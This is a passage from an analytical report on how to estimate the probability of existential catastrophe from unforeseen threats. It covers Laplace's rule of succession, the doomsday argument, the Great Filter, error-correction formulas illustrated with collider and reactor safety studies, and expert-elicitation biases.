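3. Each further safe year is more evidence of safety, so the chance rises to 83/84, then 84/85, and so on. The chance of 100 more safe years is the product 82/83 × 83/84 × ... × 181/182. Almost everything cancels, leaving 82/182, or 45 percent.
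4. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next hundred years is therefore 55 percent.

An office that reported this would cause alarm, and the evidence does not justify it. Before counting a single year, the uniform prior already implies a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the first year and only a 1 in 82 chance of surviving all 81. Few people in 1945 would have been that pessimistic. The staff can see how much depends on this by changing the starting assumption and keeping the same 81 years:

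| Assumption before counting the record | Chance of catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Laplace's, with an average yearly chance of 1 in 2 | 55 percent |
| Average yearly chance of 1 in 100 | 36 percent |
| Average yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | 8 percent |
| Average yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent |
| Equal odds that catastrophe is impossible or that Laplace's assumption holds | 0.7 percent |

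Rows two to four use the same formula but add 98, 998 and 9,998 imaginary safe years to the record. The last row is low because surviving 81 years would be very unlikely on Laplace's assumption but certain if catastrophe were impossible. Few analysts would accept that row for the total, since nuclear war is clearly possible, but it shows that the same record is compatible with almost any answer.

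A record of 81 years is too short to distinguish between the rates that the office cares about. It is strong evidence against a yearly chance of catastrophe as high as 1 in 10, because humanity would then have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving this long. The chance of surviving 81 years is 44 percent at a yearly rate of 1 in 100 and 92 percent at 1 in 1,000. Survival therefore favors the lower of those two rates by only about two to one, although the chance of catastrophe over a century is 63 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower.

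Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, identify another problem. Laplace's rule needs separate trials, and nobody can say whether a trial is a day, a year or a decade. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for ten years and two seismologists forecast the next ten. One counts a single ten-year trial and gets a 33 percent chance of an earthquake. The other counts ten one-year trials and gets 48 percent. They propose a formula that does not depend on the unit. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years is

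1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

With *T* = 81 and *t* = 100, this again gives a 55 percent chance of catastrophe, so the choice of trial did not make the number so high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version keeps the original's main weakness, which is that it gives poor guidance when the record is short and there are good reasons to think the event is rare. Both conditions fit existential catastrophe fairly well.

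The starting date is also debatable. Starting in 1760, around the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, gives 27 percent, and starting with the first modern humans gives 0.05 percent. With any starting date, the result covers catastrophes from every cause, including nuclear war, so it is an alternative to the office's total and can't go on the line for unforeseen threats. The office could reasonably use the 81 years to rule out very high totals, but not for anything else.

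### The doomsday argument

Two further arguments would raise the estimate without relying on any particular cause. One is the doomsday argument, which starts from the number of people who have lived so far. The physicist Brandon Carter, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed different forms of it. It is unrelated to Heinz von Foerster's "doomsday" equation for population growth.

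Thomas gives an example of the reasoning. Someone who has forgotten who they are thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. They then learn that they are Jacob, who exists in both worlds. The chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so the discovery makes the small world 10 times as likely as the large one.

Carter and Leslie apply this to a person's place in the order of human births. Roughly 110 billion people have been born. Suppose the office thinks there is a 10 percent chance that humanity dies out around 2126, after about 120 billion births, and a 90 percent chance that it lasts long enough for 120 trillion. If each of us is equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live, the chance of having a particular early place is 1,000 times greater in the short future. The updated chance of the short future is then

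(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1) = 99 percent.

No new fact about weapons, diseases or AI has entered the calculation, yet the risk has risen from 10 to 99 percent.

The main objection is that the reasoning ignores the evidence of one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's chance of existing is proportional to the number of people in the world. This multiplies the odds of a long future by 1,000, which exactly cancels the earlier reduction and returns the risk to 10 percent. Critics reply that the assumption also has strange results. An astronomer who accepted it would, before looking through a telescope, be almost certain of any theory that implied a trillion times as many observers as its rivals. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary probabilities rather than make them depend on what someone with no idea who they were would believe.

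*How to Select Observers* (2020) raises a simpler objection, that we were born on the Earth and did not pick it from a collection of worlds. If there is only one Earth to consider, no selection has occurred, and its present age shows only that its lifetime is at least that long.

Gott's version uses time. If the present is a random moment in humanity's whole history, there is a 95 percent chance that it falls outside the first and last 2.5 percent, in which case the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,000 and 7.8 million more years. The chance that it ends within a century is 100/200,100, or 0.05 percent, the same result as Sevilla and Erdil's formula. But if we apply Gott's method to births instead of years, and about 13 billion people are born in the next century, the chance becomes 13/123, or 11 percent.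 Nothing in the argument determines whether to use years or births, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of about 200.

It is also unclear who counts as a person for this purpose. If our descendants change so much that they no longer belong to the same group, the count could stop without anyone dying. A long period with very few births could also nearly stop the count.

The office should not add anything to "everything else" on the basis of the doomsday argument. If the argument is sound, the odds of a short future rise by the same factor for every cause, so any adjustment applies to the total rather than to unforeseen threats specifically. A note to the total could fairly mention the argument and the objections to it, since philosophers still disagree about it.

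### The Great Filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked in 1950 why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has seen any sign of it. The galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have spread across it many times over. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson suggested that something, which he called the Great Filter, must stop almost all lifeless planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. The filter may be behind us, for instance if the origin of life is extraordinarily unlikely, or it may be ahead of us, in which case civilizations like ours are common and almost all of them fail before spreading through space.

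Suppose, for illustration, that the galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets and none besides the Earth has produced even the beginnings of a visible civilization. Let *a* be the chance that a planet gets as far as we have, and *b* the chance that it then goes on to spread through space. Seeing nobody suggests that

*a* × *b* is no more than about 1 in 10 billion.

If *a* is 1 in 1,000, there have been about 10 million civilizations like ours, and *b* can be no more than about 1 in 10 million. If *a* is 1 in 100 billion, *b* could be close to 1, and the empty sky is not evidence of danger ahead for us. Some writers would therefore regard the discovery of simple life that arose independently on Mars as bad news, because it would show that one early step is easy and leave more of the filter for later steps.

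Our own existence does not help to place the filter, because any observers will find that their planet has passed all the early steps, however unlikely those were. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the apparent absence of other civilizations may need little explanation, because scientists' uncertainty about the early steps covers so many orders of magnitude that a galaxy with nobody else in it is quite likely on present knowledge. Civilizations may also stay at home, or spread in ways that we would not recognize. However, the philosopher Katja Grace pointed out that the self-indication assumption, the usual reply to the doomsday argument, makes a late filter more likely, because it favors universes with many civilizations at our stage. Anyone who uses the assumption to dismiss the doomsday argument therefore has to accept this argument for a late filter.

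The Great Filter is more relevant to unforeseen threats than the doomsday argument is. A late filter would have to stop almost every civilization, including careful ones with quite different biology and politics. Nuclear war seems too dependent on luck and diplomacy to do that. AI that destroyed its makers might spread through space and become visible. If the filter is ahead, it could well be something nobody has described, perhaps a discovery that every advanced civilization eventually makes and none survives.

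The timing of a late filter is the weak point for an assessment that ends in 2126. Suppose the staff put the chance of a late filter at 10 percent and think it is equally likely to strike in any century of the 1,000 years before humanity could spread to other stars. The chance that it strikes before 2126 is then 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. Both inputs are guesses, and a team that put the chance of a late filter at 1 percent, or allowed 10,000 years for it to strike, would get 0.1 percent or less.

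## Correcting for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Every estimate so far, including the limit based on humanity's survival, holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The office's staff could misread a source, choose a bad model or rely on a false theory. When the estimated probability is very small, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the estimate.

### The argument-failure formula

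Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬A the statement that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The first term is the report's own estimate, weighted by the chance that its argument holds. The second covers the cases in which the argument fails. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, then

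P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000,000.

That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a more likely explanation than extremely bad luck. The same applies when a report calls an event impossible, because P(X|A) is then zero but the second term remains.

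A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A report may contain an arithmetic error and still be right that an event is impossible. The formula therefore needs P(X|¬A) as well as the chance of a flaw.

### How this differs from model and parameter uncertainty

Analysts allow for some kinds of doubt. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, and model uncertainty is doubt about which model to use. Someone calculating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can vary its speed within the measurement error, then repeat the calculation with and without the pull of the other planets. These checks cover only the doubts the analyst already has, and an unnoticed error in the computer program will affect every run.

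Ord and colleagues therefore divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In the asteroid example, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model is a particular set of bodies with positions and masses, and the calculations turn the model into a probability. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

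All three parts have failed in practice. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He couldn't have allowed for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

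Kelvin's error is the most worrying type for the office. No checking of his sums or his measurements would have revealed it.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, mostly because of honest error. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. For arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. Another study found mistakes, mainly in rounding and copying, in 11 percent of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

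From this evidence they treat 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable chance of error for one simple calculation, and as an optimistic figure for a whole paper. This indirect evidence could understate or overstate the chance of error. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws could be higher. But a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion, and physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth probably take more care than the average author. The most directly relevant figure for the office may be that audits have found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in everyday use, since its table of risks is presumably a spreadsheet.

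### Igniting the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air led to one of the first scientific assessments of an existential risk. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, a year after the first bomb test. They asked whether nitrogen nuclei in very hot air could fuse and release enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from the reactions.

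The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. This guards against a wrong parameter but not against a process missing from the model, as they acknowledged. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that they left open a remote chance that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and that they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

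LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. But in a 1959 interview the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could produce such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through a colleague that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

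If the argument in LA-602 is sound, the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero, so all the risk came from the possibility that the argument was flawed. More work could reduce that possibility. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory approached the problem differently by calculating what would be needed to ignite the oceans. They found that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. With a margin that large, the conclusion that the oceans won't ignite could still be correct even if the calculations contained many errors.

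### The collider reports

In 1999 two groups of physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might produce a "killer strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would absorb the Earth. Both had theoretical reasons to think it would not, and both also argued from the fact that the Moon and stars have survived cosmic rays.

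One group calculated that the chance of a rapid disaster over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. As Kent points out, this doesn't follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million runs of ten years, so if the risk were at the group's limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63 percent. The first version of the other group's paper described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but Kent understood that the government had already approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version.

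Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. A chance of 1 in 50 million corresponds to 120 expected deaths. The second group's most cautious refined limit, 1 in 100,000, corresponds to 60,000. Kent doubted that anybody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. These are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero, but anyone who relies on a limit alone has to be willing to accept the worst case it allows.

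Kent also made a mistake, doubling the second group's most cautious limit in the published version of his paper. He corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried the figure. The error didn't affect his argument, and the same is probably true of most errors in most papers.

Ord and colleagues add that the first group's calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. They say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate of 1 in 500 million per year. That is right only if the yearly chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is more than about 1 in 1.5 million, since 0.3 percent of anything smaller is less than 1 in 500 million.

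Their strongest example of a flaw is also weaker than it was. They say that RHIC ran for five years on a faulty safety case, until Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that survivors would see a safe-looking past however great the danger. If Thomas is right about selection effects, the original argument did not have that fault. The errors Kent found are better evidence because they do not depend on a philosophical dispute.

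The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. A 2008 safety study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three successive reasons not to worry. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

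Ord and colleagues consider this a much better kind of argument, because each part covers the case where the one before it fails, but they still don't think it is enough. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They think it is overconfident to assume such a low figure without an argument for it.

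Many physicists would say that 0.15 percent is far too high. Even if the safety study contained a serious error, the LHC could destroy the Earth only if it made black holes, which most theories do not predict, and if those black holes then behaved in several unexpected ways. That may be correct, and it is the kind of argument the three authors criticized the safety study for leaving out.

### When physicists' predictions meet results

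Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", when chance alone would produce a signal that strong less than once in a million tries. Even so, many such claims of new physics have turned out to be wrong. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy appeared to show particles moving faster than light because of a problem with a fiber-optic cable and a clock. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope appeared to detect gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal came at least partly from dust in our galaxy. In both cases a fluke was as unlikely as calculated, but the calculation didn't include the error that led to the mistaken result.

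Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, tested two ways of allowing for such mistakes. One treats each measurement as possibly worthless, in which case the analyst returns to what they believed before seeing it. The other assumes that every measurement contains some truth but may be inaccurate, with its uncertainty understated. In three case studies, both methods typically doubled the ordinary range of uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. The two methods usually agreed to within a factor of about ten.

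One case was laser fusion, in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel until it gives out more energy than the lasers put in. Physicists had repeatedly underestimated how much laser energy they would need. The designers of the National Ignition Facility in California expected 1 megajoule to be enough, but early experiments with nearly 2 megajoules failed. Hatfield took an illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1, and calculated a range with a 90 percent probability of containing the energy needed.

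| Method | 90 percent range |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | 9 to 12 megajoules |
| Estimate may be worthless | 7 to 33 megajoules |
| Estimate may be off target and overconfident | 4 to 73 megajoules |

In December 2022 the facility succeeded with about 2 megajoules, which is below all three ranges, so widening a range does not guarantee that it will contain the true value. The original estimate was an example, although Hatfield says it was comparable to others of the time. Physicists had been too optimistic for decades, and a correction based on that history would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

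### Rockets and reactors

Engineers have a better record to learn from, because their systems fail often enough for the failures to be counted. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett set out to measure how far actual risk exceeds calculated risk in new systems. Their main case is the Space Shuttle. Among the official and contract studies done before 1986, one estimated the chance of losing a crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight, and another at about 1 in 35. A later model that incorporated the lessons of both fatal accidents put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

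To isolate the effect of what engineers had missed, Benjamin and colleagues removed the knowledge gained from the accidents from this model. They estimated that just before the loss of Challenger in 1986, the true risk was about 5 times as high as a thorough analysis at the time would have shown. By the 87th flight the ratio was about 3. Both ratios compare the same model with and without hindsight, not a real forecast with a real outcome. The model may also somewhat overestimate the risk. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, which it did.

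Rockets in general show a similar pattern. Across 15 systems, 28 percent of each system's first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches over the long run. Nobody had calculated the risk in advance for most of these rockets, so the fourfold gap measures how much engineers learned by flying, and only indirectly how much they had overlooked.

Benjamin and colleagues turned their findings into rough guidelines for how far to raise a calculated risk before a system's first use:

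| System | Multiply the calculated risk by |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, with a failure rate that has leveled off | 1 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety first | about 2 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety first and open management | about 3 |
| The same, but with cost or schedule at least as important as safety, and hierarchical management | about 5 |
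| Extreme time pressure, with safety clearly second | up to 10 |

The last rows do not suit the office's AI line, even though companies are developing new technology under intense competition. The guidelines are meant for a calculated risk that comes from a full analysis and agrees with experience of similar systems, and no such analysis exists for AI. Multiplying a 10 percent estimate by 10 would also make catastrophe certain.

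The margins also provide little evidence about unforeseen threats. Benjamin and colleagues class both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. Engineers knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that foam could hit the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. The evidence is therefore a stronger reason to raise the estimates for named threats than to raise the one for "everything else".

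In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study predicted one nuclear core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,080 years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, four times the predicted rate. Rose and Sweeting instead estimate one per 3,704 reactor-years, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, partly depending on whether Fukushima counts once or three times.

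The accident rate was four times the prediction, but three accidents are a small sample. If the prediction had been exactly right for all reactors, there would have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more accidents. The study also covered American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened at an American reactor. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that the study did not assess.

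Hatfield, drawing on the work of John Downer and M. V. Ramana, notes that some more recent reactor assessments claim much lower failure rates, down to one per million years. If that had been true of every reactor so far, the chance of three accidents would have been less than one in a million. Supporters can reply that the figure applies to newer and safer designs. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) makes the similar point that the industry fixes weaknesses after each accident, so the past rate may not continue. Rose and Sweeting looked for this kind of learning and found little or none, depending on which list of accidents they used. A million-year claim for a new design also can't come from experience. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2021) argues that, partly for this reason, such assessments rest on different foundations from most engineering knowledge.

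The error seems to grow as the stated probability falls. A thorough Shuttle analysis might have been wrong by a factor of 5, but the study that put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 was wrong by a factor of roughly 80 to 800, if the later figure of 1 in 12 is right. The argument-failure formula predicts this pattern, because a fixed chance of error matters more when the stated probability is smaller. The office should therefore not apply a multiplier of 5 from rocket engineering to a claim of one in a billion.

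### The chance of disaster given a flaw

The main objection to the formula is that P(X|¬A) is itself a guess. In the first example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw led to a risk of one in a million. The answer would stay at one in a billion if the catastrophe were no more likely when the report is flawed, and would rise to 1 in 1,000 if the catastrophe were certain in that case. The result can therefore vary by a factor of a million depending on a number nobody knows, so the formula does not really estimate the risk.

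Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what P(X|¬A) should be for the LHC. They reply that analysts can still reduce the other factor, P(¬A), by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The guess about P(X|¬A) then matters much less.

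A second argument provides less protection if it can fail for the same reasons as the first. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray evidence about colliders relies on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both the theoretical and the observational case. If half the errors that would break one argument would also break the other, the chance that both fail is 1 in 2,000, only half the chance with one argument. The office should ask what each argument assumes before counting it as a separate check. A team from another field that starts from different data is more useful than a second team repeating the same calculation, although repetition does catch arithmetic errors. The three authors also suggest appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real while a "blue team" attempts a neutral assessment.

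Analysts sometimes have grounds for estimating P(X|¬A). Hatfield's first method suggests starting with what the analyst would have believed without the report. Other evidence can also limit the estimate. For example, humanity's long survival caps the risk of natural extinction at about 0.7 percent per century, so if an asteroid calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, that possibility could add only about 7 in a million to the extinction risk per century.

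A more sweeping objection is that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument could be wrong. But if there is only a 10 percent chance that they were right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

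### Where the correction changes the answer

The correction is large only when the second term is large compared with the first. This table keeps both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1 in 1,000:

| Stated risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.99 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

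The estimate in the first row falls slightly. The formula averages two probabilities, so it lowers an estimate higher than P(X|¬A) and raises a lower one. Doubt about an argument is therefore a reason to expect more danger only when the argument implies hardly any.

The estimates for nuclear war and AI come from much weaker arguments than those about colliders, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would be absurdly low for them. Suppose the staff put the nuclear line at 0.1 percent but think there is a 30 percent chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case they would say 2 percent. The corrected figure is

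0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percent.

That is nearly seven times the original, even though 0.1 percent is not a tiny probability. The staff should apply this correction to the nuclear line itself. If they also raised "everything else" because their analysis of nuclear war might be wrong, they would count the same doubt twice.

For hazards that scientists have examined and dismissed, the correction barely changes the total risk. Fifty such hazards, each with a corrected risk of one in a million, add up to 0.005 percent, which is negligible next to named threats of 10 percent. The correction matters more in deciding whether to run a particular experiment, because the decision concerns that risk alone and not running the experiment avoids it. With 8 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of killing everyone equals 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

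## Asking experts to put a number on "everything else"

Nobody has an argument that leads to a probability for "everything else", so an analyst has no argument to correct. The office can still ask well-informed people how likely they think it is. Psychologists have studied a small version of that question since the 1970s and found that people's answers depend a great deal on which other causes are listed beside "everything else".

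### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide the delays among the branches. One group of 93 students saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

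Students who remembered the missing branches should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of it they moved, and gives results for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
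| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8 percent | 14.0 percent |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1 percent | 22.7 percent |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1 percent | 21.5 percent |

Students with the full tree gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems" and 39 percent to the three branches removed in the first row. When those branches were removed, only about 6 of the 39 points moved to "all other problems". The rest went to the branches that students could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

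Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. On average, the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41 percent of the missing share, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same short tree. But with only 29 mechanics, the difference could be due to chance. A second study repeated the main result and found that people with a short tree also thought starting failures overall were less common. A short list of threats could therefore lower the office's total as well as its catch-all.

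The "correct" shares in the table come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, and nobody checked them against garage records. The experiment therefore shows that people are inconsistent, but not which answer is closer to the truth. The students had presumably heard of ignition trouble and only needed to remember it, whereas nobody on a panel can remember a monster. The result therefore applies most directly to familiar threats that the office left off its list, such as climate change.

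Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might judge causes by how easily they come to mind, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might assume a printed tree is nearly complete. The experiment mainly supported the first explanation, with some support for the second and none for the third. Warning a panel that the list is incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much. Panelists would do better to write down missing threats themselves before giving any numbers.

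### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same thing as "death from an accident", but people usually judge the longer description more probable. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a hypothesis H, and s(A) is the same for the alternative A, then

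judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Listing the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call unpacking it, usually increases its support, so the wording of a question can change an expert's estimate even when the risks are the same. Suppose a panelist must say how likely it is that an existential catastrophe, if one happens, will come from a cause not on the office's list. If "everything else" has a support of 1 and the named causes have 9, the answer is 10 percent. If the office instead describes "everything else" as climate change, permanent dictatorship, physics experiments "and anything nobody has thought of", its support might rise to 3, and the answer would be 3/12, or 25 percent. If the office instead splits its AI line into several routes and raises the support for the named causes to 14, the answer falls to 1/15, or about 7 percent.

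One possible explanation is that people take the examples as a hint from the questioner. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit of the respondent's phone number. That digit could not be a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

The theory has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them add up to 100 percent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that in their experiments. A panel might give a 70 percent chance that the cause will be on the list, while a similar panel gives a 15 percent chance that it will not, leaving 15 percent unaccounted for. The office can check for this by asking the question both ways.

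Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In 2004 the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people judged a category less probable when the examples given were unusual ones. Examples of the catch-all are often strange, so a panelist who has just read about fatally addictive computer games, one of Pamlin and Armstrong's examples, may well give "everything else" a lower figure than one who has read no examples.

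### The published figures

Very few people have published an estimate for unforeseen threats. According to Dickens, a 2018 survey of existential risk estimates by Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard found only one source that covered them, the report by Pamlin and Armstrong. Two years later, Ord estimated 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks and 1 in 50 for other human-caused risks.

Pamlin and Armstrong estimate a 0.1 percent chance that "Unknown Consequences" will cause an "infinite impact" within 100 years. They define this as the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering from which civilization never recovers. Over the same period, they estimate a 5 percent chance of passing an "infinite threshold", an event bad enough that it could set off a chain leading to such an outcome. They describe the available estimates as experts' best guesses, which provide only a preliminary order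 of magnitude.

Ord's 1 in 30 is about 33 times the 0.1 percent figure, but part of that gap comes from different definitions. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dystopia in which nobody starves and civilization never collapses. Pamlin and Armstrong's definition excludes at least some such dystopias, and they put bad global governance under a separate heading, with no estimate. But their unknown risks include hostile aliens and disastrous physics experiments, which Ord puts in his "other" line. Adding that line to Ord's 1 in 30 would widen the gap to 53 times.

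The same two sources also disagree about threats that everybody can name:

| Threat | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong, infinite impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3 percent | 0.1 percent | 33 |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3 percent | 0.01 percent | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percent | 0.005 percent | 20 |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01 percent | 0.00003 percent | 330 |
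| Asteroids | 0.0001 percent | 0.00013 percent | 0.8 |

The ratio for unforeseen threats doesn't stand out from the ratios for the other threats. Ord is generally more pessimistic, except about asteroids, for which both sources have good data. Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap, since a supervolcano is unlikely to lead to a stable dystopia. The two sources agree more closely on how the threats rank. Both put unforeseen threats above nuclear war and below the top of their range for AI.

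Pamlin and Armstrong's figures also imply that an unknown event that passes the threshold has a 1 in 50 chance of going on to an infinite impact (0.1 divided by 5), while a nuclear war that passes it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.005 divided by 5). It is hard to see how anyone could know that an event they cannot describe is 20 times as likely as a nuclear war to go on to an infinite impact once it passes the threshold. Ord's 3.3 percent lies between their two figures for unknown events, 0.1 and 5 percent, so an office that quoted only the lower one would exaggerate the disagreement.

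### How much Ord's total depends on the two lines

Ord's four largest estimates are 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks and 1 in 50 for other risks. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) = 17.6 percent.

This is close to his total of 1 in 6 in *The Precipice*. Leaving out the "unforeseen" and "other" lines gives 1 − (9/10 × 29/30), or 13 percent, so about a quarter of the total comes from the two lines with the least analysis behind them.

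The assumption that these risks are independent is doubtful. Dickens points out that a sufficiently capable and friendly AI might remove nearly all human-caused risks, including ones nobody has identified. If so, the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe depends on how AI turns out. The effect on the total is probably modest, because adding Ord's four figures gives 18.7 percent.

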